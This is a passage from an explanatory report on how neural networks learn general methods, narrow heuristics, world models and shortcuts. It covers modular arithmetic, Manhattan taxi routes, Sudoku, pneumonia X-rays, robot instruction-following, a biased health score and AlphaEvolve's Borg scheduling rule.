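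Removing any one of these five frequencies from the network's output increased its error sharply, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. So the network relied on the five frequencies, and the rest of its output was slightly harmful noise.

Nanda and colleagues also used the frequencies to track how the network changed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, it mostly memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the five frequencies increasingly worsened its performance on the training pairs, so the general method was already forming while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy jumped only when the network lost what it had memorised. A penalty on large weights drove this change, because the general method needed smaller weights. Without this or a similar preference for simpler solutions, the delayed improvement did not occur. With enough training data, training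 and test error fell together, without the delay.

Other networks learn different methods for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues, who found a procedure they named "pizza" and showed that one network can run several procedures in parallel. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports delayed generalisation and the same kind of trigonometry as the circular method in an image-generating model that does modular addition with pictures instead of symbols.

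Multiplication on a clock seemed messier than addition because networks appeared to need every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to how the networks were analyzed. On a clock with 7 hours, 3² is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7, and 3³ is 6, because 27 is 6 more than 21. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5 on this clock. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 12 is 5 more than 7. Once the researchers described numbers by their exponents, the network's method looked as orderly as the one for addition. A calculation that looks like a jumble of special cases may therefore be a general method described in the wrong terms.

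The clock network and the language models both add up partial scores that each leave several answers open. A rule about the last digit repeats every ten numbers, much like a wave. But each of the clock network's five waves applies to every pair by the same formula, and together they always give the right answer. The heuristics in Llama3-8B activate only for some sums, and sometimes fail to activate when they should.

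### How varied the training data are

The clock network moved from memorising to a general method. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a case where training can also lead from a general method to memorising. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from the input, with the weights unchanged. They trained a small transformer on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a source in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. One chain might follow A with C 60% of the time, and another only 5%.

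The network can predict the next symbol in two main ways. The first is to use the sequence so far to identify which training chain produced it, then apply that chain's probabilities, which are stored in the network's weights. This is memorising, although it also works on new sequences from the training chains. The second is to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count what came next. If the current symbol is A, and C followed six of its ten earlier occurrences, the network predicts C with a probability of about 60%. This method also works for chains that were not in the training data. Each method has a cruder version that uses only how often each symbol occurs, so there are four methods in all.

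Whether the network memorised the training chains or learned a general method depended largely on how many different chains there were. With fewer than about 94, it went on to memorise them, while with more it learned to count what followed each symbol. But with up to an estimated 7,000 chains, it switched to memorising if trained long enough, because that predicts the training chains slightly better. The researchers expect the general method to last above that number.

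The threshold of 94 depends on which method develops faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general method without changing the network's structure, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving part of the network the identity of the chain it was processing, the threshold rose about tenfold. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with different methods. The threshold of 7,000 seems to depend on how many chains the network can store. It is an extrapolation from how long the network took to memorise smaller collections.

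Patching supports this account of memorising. The researchers took the activations that summarise which chain a sequence comes from and copied them from one sequence into another. The network then predicted the second sequence using the first one's probabilities.

Neither number would apply to a language model, which has far more weights and trains on text that no short list of chains could produce. But the experiment shows that the same network can learn either kind of rule, and that more training on the same data can replace a general method with a narrower one.

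### A map of Manhattan

A network that predicts a taxi's next turn might learn a street map, or only which turns usually follow others. A map would be a world model, an internal representation of how the things behind the data are arranged and how they change. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of directions through Manhattan, each preceded by its start and destination. They trained some networks on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some on random walks.

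The networks all chose legal turns almost 100% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But legal moves are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without seeing the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

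Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the networks allowed the same onward journeys after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. The network trained on random walks passed in only about half of the cases, and the others did much worse. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Forced detours also led the networks to make illegal turns. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

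Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same kind of networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection near the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they added the pattern for a random intersection instead.

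The network also represented the direction of the destination. Changing this representation made the taxi head in the new direction. With it removed, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the strange routes to how the network stores its map. It represents each of more than 4,500 intersections as a pattern across the same 1,600 numbers, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the current position. This happened mostly on long rides, at positions still far from the destination. Such positions made up 5.4% of those in the test but only 0.1% of those in normal use. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after each move, the share of rides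 without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

They also re-examined the test with two routes to the same place. In all 146 pairs they inspected, the network had the right intersection at the end of both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed. In those 94, the errors arose later, during the onward journey.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the other networks did much worse on both kinds of test. In the detour test, the researchers usually replaced the network's choice with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

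| Training routes | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Rides completed despite forced detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues were therefore wrong to infer from bad routes that the network trained on random walks had a bad map. The reanalysis mostly supports their conclusion about the other two networks. The failures are real for all three, since even a network with a good map takes wrong turns if it loses track of its location.

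Random walks cover many more combinations of streets than shortest routes do, which fits the finding that networks trained on varied data tend to learn general methods. But the random-walk training set was also the largest, with 91 million routes against 31 million and 2.9 million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. Network size can't explain the whole difference, because the network trained with simulated traffic was as large as the one trained on random walks.

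### Rows, columns and boxes

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained a transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, which included making guesses and undoing those that failed. The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

Probes could identify the digit in each cell only about 80% of the time, but they could always tell whether a given digit already appeared in a given row, column or box, which determines whether that digit may go in a cell. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the activations so that a digit seemed to be already present in the row, column and box of the cell the network was about to fill. The network's preferred move changed in 99% of cases.

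The same network also contains very narrow rules. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in its last layer that each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. Such a neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for that cell, and the correct digit comes out highest because earlier layers have already scored it above the others. When the board had two such cells, switching off the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill reduced the probability of that move by 0.59 and hardly affected the other cell.

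This is one network trained on one kind of puzzle, but it has both an accurate representation of the constraints and 91 neurons that each serve one cell, and it needs both to make its moves. Finding either narrow rules or a world model in a network therefore doesn't rule out the other.

### Could heuristics be all there is?

Some researchers suspect that a large enough collection of heuristics, with later ones using the results of earlier ones, could account for everything a neural network does. The findings on arithmetic and the 91 Sudoku neurons fit this idea. It would also explain why networks can be very good at some tasks and poor at similar ones. If the idea is right, researchers could explain an output by finding the heuristics behind it, without understanding the whole network.

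Any calculation can be broken down into simple rules if there is no limit on their number, so the claim that networks learn many small rules predicts nothing about a particular network unless it is more specific. A testable version would limit, for example, how many other rules each rule may depend on, or how often a rule may change its function from one input to another. Even if each rule is simple, the whole network may still be hard to understand, just as a computer is hard to understand despite being made of simple logic gates. Defenders of the claim answer that people may need to follow only a few rules at a time to explain a particular output.

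The disagreement is partly about words. Column addition consists of memorised sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Each piece is small, but together they can add numbers of any length. So the size of the pieces matters less than whether they combine into a method that works for every case. The clock network's method works for all 12,769 of its pairs, whereas Llama3-8B's heuristics sometimes give wrong answers even for numbers below 300.

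Planning is harder to explain as a reaction to familiar patterns. The first turn of a shortest route depends on the streets that come later, yet a network found such routes between pairs of places it had never seen together. The compass in the random-walk network kept the taxi heading in a chosen direction over 12 moves. Both results are evidence of behaviour that takes a distant goal into account, but they don't show that either network compares possible futures before it moves. A compass can guide a taxi one turn at a time without comparing routes, and the network that was best at shortest routes had a poor map and failed when forced off its route.

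The Sudoku solutions contain search in a stricter sense. When no digit is certain, the solution records a guess, follows its consequences, and goes back to try another digit if the guess leads to a contradiction. But the steps are written out in the text, so the network doesn't have to do the whole search within a single calculation.

### One step and many

A language model sends its input through its layers once to produce each token. Nikankin and colleagues studied such single passes, so their results do not cover what a model can do when it writes out its work. To work out 226 − 68 in writing, a model can borrow ten and write 16 − 8 = 8 for the units, then borrow again and write 11 − 6 = 5 for the tens, then write 1 for the hundreds. Each step needs only a small subtraction, and the model can read the earlier results from the text. A set of heuristics that is unreliable for three-digit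 numbers may be very reliable for these steps. A model that can run programs may only need to write "226 − 68" in the right place and copy the result.

The models in the arithmetic study also date from 2024 or earlier. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated, because the best systems could solve nearly all of the tier's advanced mathematics problems. Llama3-8B's use of heuristics therefore doesn't show that current systems can't do difficult mathematics.

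The benchmark result doesn't show how those systems work inside, though. A correct solution could come from a general method within each pass, from many small rules combined and checked through written steps, or from a program the model calls. To tell these apart, researchers would have to intervene on the newer models' activations, and also change or remove the written steps and the tools to see whether the answer changes.

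## Why do learned rules sometimes give right answers for the wrong reasons?

A network can get almost every test case right and still rely on a rule that has nothing to do with the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut. It works on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails on systematically different data that the intended rule would handle. They compare this to an experiment in which rats seemed to distinguish the colours painted on the walls of a maze, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer tell the colours apart once the researchers controlled for smell.

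In one demonstration, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but because it had learned to use location instead of shape, it did no better than guessing when location no longer matched the category.

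At least three rules fit the training pictures: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing the network on held-back pictures would show whether it had memorised coincidences, but not which of these rules it had learned, because all three work on those pictures too. The people who made the task wanted the network to use shape, but nothing in the data favoured shape over the other two rules. The design of the network can help. A convolutional network, for example, can't rely on location, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture.

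### Why the easier cue tends to win

Suppose a model classifies pictures of stars and moons by adding two weighted features. Shape and the target output are both +1 for a star and −1 for a moon. Location always matches shape in training, but it is +3 for the star's corner and −3 for the moon's. If both weights start at zero, training raises each in proportion to the size of its feature, until they reach 0.1 for shape and 0.3 for location. The model then fits every training picture exactly, with location supplying 90% of each output. For a star in the moon's corner, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model classifies it as a moon.

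A few exceptions in the data correct a model's reliance on the wrong feature only slowly. If 1% of the training pictures show an object in the wrong corner, only one pair of weights fits all the pictures, 1 for shape and 0 for location. But training on the average squared error approaches this pair about 280 times more slowly than it reached the first pair. A developer who stops training early gets a model that still relies mainly on location.

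Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, saw the same order in a neural network trained to separate coloured handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, with colour as a shortcut. The network learned to use colour almost at once, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the answer. Using fewer examples for each weight update reduced that reliance.

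A learner that prefers short rules can also choose a shortcut. Yang and colleagues describe a learner that should accept any string made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. There are 30 strings of one to four digits, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings is right about all 30, and it can be shorter than a rule that checks the order and compares the counts. A learner that chooses the shortest fitting rule would then choose the list, which rejects 000111 and every longer correct string. Training on longer strings would lengthen the list but not the general rule. For strings of up to 40 digits, the list needs 20 entries with 420 digits in total.

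People can exploit this tendency. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) discusses "unlearnable examples", which are images with added patterns that are very easy to learn. A network trained on them does very badly on ordinary images, probably because it learned the patterns instead of the objects.

### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on scans from the NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new scans from those two systems and on scans from Indiana.

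The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the two systems it had trained on, but only 0.815 on the scans from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the scans with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of the scans without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH scan gives an AUC of 0.861, without looking at any lungs. A network trained to detect the source of a scan correctly identified more than 99.9% of the scans from each of the two. Geirhos and colleagues mention one possible clue to the source, a hospital-specific metal token visible on the scan.

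This shows only that a network could use the hospital to predict pneumonia. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital system. Each set had 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When pneumonia was equally common at both systems, the network did about as well on scans from Indiana as on new scans from the training systems. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one system, the network did better on new scans from the training systems, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue.

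The size of the drop is less certain. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUC there is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on a single system did not do significantly worse in Indiana than on new scans from their own system.

A fall in performance on new data doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on its original X-rays and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, covering almost another year of the pandemic. Changes in the patients or the disease could cause such a drop even if the model used only signs of illness.

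### Judging sentences by the words they share

One standard test of language understanding asks whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering with three rules of thumb:

- Accept the second sentence if all its words appear in the first. This fails for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".
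- Accept it if it is an unbroken stretch of the first. This fails for "The judge near the lawyer slept" and "The lawyer slept".
- Accept it if it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. This fails for "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" and "The judge slept".

These rules often give the right answer on ordinary sentence pairs, so the usual test could not reveal them. McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, with many pairs on which the rules fail. Models trained on a standard collection of sentence pairs, including BERT, a leading language model at the time, did very poorly on it. On the pairs where the rules fail, BERT scored far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it was consistently following the wrong rule.

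In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in random details of training. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as the one above about the judge and the lawyer, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

### Equal scores, different rules

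The training data and the ordinary test don't determine which of several rules the training procedure will produce, and these rules behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

They illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects *β* others per day at the start and stays infectious for *D* days on average, so early infections grow at a daily rate of *β* − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.2 if *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if *β* is 0.6 and *D* is 2.5. The early case numbers therefore fit both versions equally well. But the share of people infected at the peak is

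1 − (1 + ln(*βD*)) / (*βD*)

which is 30% for the first version and 6% for the second. A health service that planned its hospital beds using the early fit alone could be wrong by a factor of five.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a neural-network image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy differed much more when the photographs were distorted in certain ways, for example by pixelation. If a developer deploys the copy with the best score on ordinary photographs, its behaviour on distorted ones depends largely on chance. Testing the copies on distorted photographs before choosing one would help, provided the developer can guess which distortions will matter.

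### Robots that ignore their instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained such models to place a cup on the left or the right. In one experiment, the demonstrations for "left" always had a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, while those for "right" had a green cup and no towel. The robot could therefore do every training task correctly without reading the instruction.

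To test whether the robot followed the cue instead of the instruction, the researchers crossed the two. They showed the robot the purple cup and the towel but told it to use the right-hand target, and did the reverse with the green cup, so following the cue would lead it to the wrong target. One model, SmolVLA-V1, succeeded in every trial with the familiar pairings but followed the cue in every crossed trial. When cup colour was the only cue, it followed the cue in 17.5% of crossed trials and succeeded in 57.5%.

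A similar test in simulation always paired each of two tasks with its own camera angle. The last column shows the success rate after a remedy called task scrubbing.

| Model | Success, familiar pairing | Success, crossed | Followed the cue, crossed | Success, crossed, after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 64% |
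| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 73% |

SmolVLA never followed the cue, yet it succeeded in only 10% of the crossed trials. Without a separate count of the times a robot did the wrong task, SmolVLA's failures would have looked like evidence of a shortcut. The models trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone can't explain why some relied on the shortcut and others did not.

Gerigk and colleagues then blocked the flow of information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. In the early layers, the image pushed all three models they examined towards the cue. Later layers in SmolVLA used the instruction to correct this, but in models prone to shortcuts the correction was weak or even went in the wrong direction.

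Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that early and deep layers of image classifiers contribute differently to reliance on misleading cues. In one test, they added a handwritten digit to the corner of each photograph, and the digit nearly always matched the photograph's category. They trained pairs of networks that shared some layers, so that part of a network could learn from photographs with matching digits while the rest learned from photographs with random ones. The early layers contributed mostly by picking up the digit, and the deeper layers by losing information about the object itself. No single block of layers accounted for the whole effect, and the pattern varied with the data and the type of network, so repairing one particular layer is unlikely to work in general.

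### Shortcuts in step-by-step reasoning

Written reasoning gives a language model more text in which to find cues. Yang and colleagues planted six different cues in worked solutions to arithmetic problems. One was an intermediate result that always equalled the final answer, and another was whether the answer appeared at an odd or even position in the text. Small language models trained on these solutions got at least 99.7% of similar problems right. When the cues no longer matched the answers, accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the models gave the answer suggested by the cue in 70% to 99% of cases.

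Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, tested six commercial and open language models on 1,360 questions about cause and effect. They argue that rewarding a model only for its final answer can strengthen bad reasoning, because a model that mistakes a correlation for a cause still gets the full reward whenever its answer happens to be right. The argument is sound as far as the reward goes, since the reward for a given answer is the same however the model reached it.

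GPT-5.2, the newest model Chang and Geng tested, answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. It corrected about a quarter of its roughly 50 errors when given feedback on the answer alone, and 77.6% when given criticism of its causal reasoning. Chang and Geng report that the model confused correlation with causation in 3.7% of cases, but this is the share of questions it got wrong, so it doesn't measure how many correct answers came from bad reasoning. To measure that, researchers would need pairs of questions with the same correlation but different causal answers, much like the crossed trials with the robots.

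### When the target is wrong

In all these cases, the model used a poor cue to predict the right target, but a system can also use good cues to predict the wrong target. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial score that a US health system used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted how much each patient would cost, as a proxy for their need for care.

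The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year, partly because they had less access to it. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that qualified patients automatically for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients.

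Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the score's developer on a new target that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness of Black patients at a given score by 84%.

The remedies for shortcuts would not have solved this problem, because the bias did not depend on any change between training and use. A more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced it. Even a careful test on new patients would have missed the bias if it only compared predicted cost with actual cost. Finding it required comparing the scores with a separate measure of health.

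### When a shortcut is a real regularity

Cows usually stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that many shortcuts come from natural relationships like this one. They also report that networks often fail to recognise a cow on a beach. People use context too, and recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings. A model that partly relies on grass may be adequate for a farmer who only wants to find cows in photographs of pastures and forests.

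Whether the grass counts as a shortcut depends on the definition. Li and colleagues distinguish three in current use. A cue may be a shortcut because it fails when the data change, because it doesn't cause the label, or because tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt it. Grass is always a shortcut under the causal definition, as is the red text in Graham's spam filter. Under the definition based on changed data, grass is a shortcut only when cows appear elsewhere. That definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a system, because it concerns the inputs the system will receive.

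The higher rate of pneumonia in the Mount Sinai scans doesn't justify the X-ray network's reliance on the hospital system, even if the data stay the same. A doctor who knew nothing else about two patients would also consider the one from Mount Sinai more likely to have pneumonia, but knowing the system doesn't help to decide which of its patients to treat first. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the combined scans, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone. Much of the 0.931 came from ranking patients at one system against patients at the other, which a doctor at either would have no reason to do.

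### What the remedies need to know

Most remedies require developers to know something about the shortcut in advance. Worst-group training divides the training data into groups, such as stars in the usual corners and stars in the wrong ones, and reduces the error in whichever group has the highest error. A rule based on location might be right for 99% of all pictures but 0% of those with an object in the wrong corner, so this method would penalise it heavily. Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, combined the method with stronger limits on overfitting and improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. But the method needs labels showing which examples each shortcut affects, as Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation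 Models*.

Invariance methods look for rules that hold in several environments, such as different hospitals, and penalise rules that work in only some of them. Developers don't have to name the shortcut, but they need environments in which its link to the target differs. If stars appear in the same corners in every environment, a rule based on location will hold as well as one based on shape. The early evidence was also disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods it was compared with.

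Developers can also hide the misleading information from a model. Yang and colleagues trained a model that sees only the part of a problem it is currently solving. When the planted cues stopped matching the answers, this model still got 86.0% to 99.7% right. The method works well when a problem divides cleanly into parts, because the developer knows what each step can ignore. It is harder to apply to a medical scan, where nobody can list all the relevant pixels.

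Task scrubbing, the remedy in the robot table, makes the cue less stable without removing it. During training, a second model is trained to predict the task from the image features, while the training procedure keeps changing those features to make the predictions fail. The instruction then becomes a more stable signal of the task than the image features. After this training, the robot models relied on the cue much less, although probes could still recover the task from the image features.

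The method has drawbacks. For π0.5, one of three training runs still followed the cue about 90% of the time, and average success with the familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues also used success on crossed trials to choose how strongly to apply the method. A developer who didn't know the cue couldn't run those trials and might get worse results. Their experiments involved only two tasks at a time.

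Sun and colleagues had people mark the relevant objects in videos of robots, trained a small model to predict these marks, and used its predictions to direct a robot model's attention. With ordinary training, the robot model π0.5 succeeded in 90% of trials on a simulated coffee-making task, but in only 58% when the researchers put a few unrelated objects on the table. With the marks, it succeeded in 92% of trials without the unrelated objects and 85% with them. The people marking the videos needed to know which objects mattered, but didn't need to know which distractions the robot would meet.

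Counterfactual examples change part of an input and keep the right answer the same. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds the regions of an image that a model relies on most, replaces them with neutral content, and trains the model on the result. If a model recognises swans only by their heads, it then has to learn from the necks and wings as well. For one model, this raised accuracy by 5.7% on standard photographs and by 18.0% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Nobody has to name a shortcut in advance, but the edited image must still show the object. If an edit removed most of the swan, the model could learn to label lakes as swans. Chen and colleagues therefore reject edits that change the image's content too much.

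More varied data can help with any of these problems, but only if the relevant features vary. A few thousand photographs of cows on beaches and roads might teach a network to distinguish cows from grass, but a million more of cows on grass would not. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts. In the X-ray study, making pneumonia equally common at both hospital systems, without adding any scans, meant that the network no longer gained from recognising where a scan came from. But Zech and colleagues could only do this because they already suspected that the hospital mattered.

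## Can people find out which rule a system used?

Zech and colleagues could test whether the X-ray network relied on the hospital because they already suspected it did. When people can read a model's rules, they may also notice problems that nobody suspected.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided not to use them on patients, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

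Another program in the project learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but the researchers could read what it had learned. One rule predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017) recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. This early and often intensive care brought their death rate below that of other patients.

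The rule was therefore accurate only while asthma patients kept getting this care, and the project wanted to use the predictions to decide who should get it. Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, while those with asthma die 8% of the time under intensive care but would die 20% of the time at home. The model learns the 8%, because the records contain hardly any asthma patients whom doctors sent home. Testing the model on held-back patients wouldn't reveal the problem, since those with asthma received the same care. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that learning such rules actually improves a model's score on the test set.

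The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but they had only inferred this. They could have tested it by changing "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record and comparing the predictions, but without the readable rule they would have had no particular reason to try asthma. They also knew ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns. If pregnant women also received prompt treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could correct this by changing one weight.

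Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up one curve for each feature and a small chart for each of a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Logistic regression is the special case with only straight lines and no pairs. The new model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees. It again linked asthma to a lower risk. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care explains these patterns too. The curve for heart rate also revealed that the records contained no values between 40 and 120, apparently because they gave normal heart rates as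 zero.

People could find the asthma problem by reading the model, but they couldn't get the right weight for asthma from the data. Somebody has to judge how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma who don't get hospital care. Deleting asthma from the records before training might not help, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing. Caruana recommends keeping such features and editing the finished model. He adds that an insurer who wants to predict deaths under current care should leave the rule as it is.

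The asthma rule was also unusually easy to spot because it pointed in the wrong direction. A curve that pointed the right way but was twice as steep as it should be might look sensible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of flats with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes.

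### A short rule for Google's data centres

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory, its free processors are stranded, because no further job can use them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind found a better rule for choosing between machines.

AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve programs. People supply a starting program and a way to score new versions. The models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each result. It keeps promising versions as starting points for more changes. For Borg, it started from the rule Google was already using, and a simulator scored each new version on past workloads.

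The rule it found first calculates what share of a machine's free processing power and free memory the job would take:

`cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu`

`mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem`

It then gives the machine this score:

`-1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual + mem_residual / cpu_residual + cpu_residual / mem_residual)`

A higher score is better. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it:

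| Free on the machine | Share of cores | Share of memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| 16 cores, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.80 | −4.56 |
| 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.20 |

The two ratios at the end of the formula add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. This counts against the second machine, where the job would leave 12 cores with only 4 GB of memory. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, so the job goes to the third machine. An engineer can work this out from the formula and calculate in advance where the rule will place any job.

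But the formula doesn't show why this balance between the terms suits Google's workloads. The evidence that it does comes from testing. Google tried the rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, found that it did better than the old rule, and introduced it in all its data centres. Measurements there matched the simulator's results. According to the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had by then been in use for over a year. These are the company's own figures, which outsiders can't check without access to its data centres.

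Google chose this rule over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to do the scoring. Novikov and colleagues say the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, but they give no figures for this comparison. A bad score has limited consequences, because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

Some of AlphaEvolve's results are harder to follow. It can rewrite hundreds of lines of code. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean calls one of its circuit designs counterintuitive.

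### A less readable model in the same scheduler

Borg also uses a learned model that is much harder to read. It predicts how long a virtual machine (VM) will keep running. A VM is a software-based computer that shares a physical machine with others. With these predictions, Borg can group VMs so that whole physical machines become empty at a useful time.

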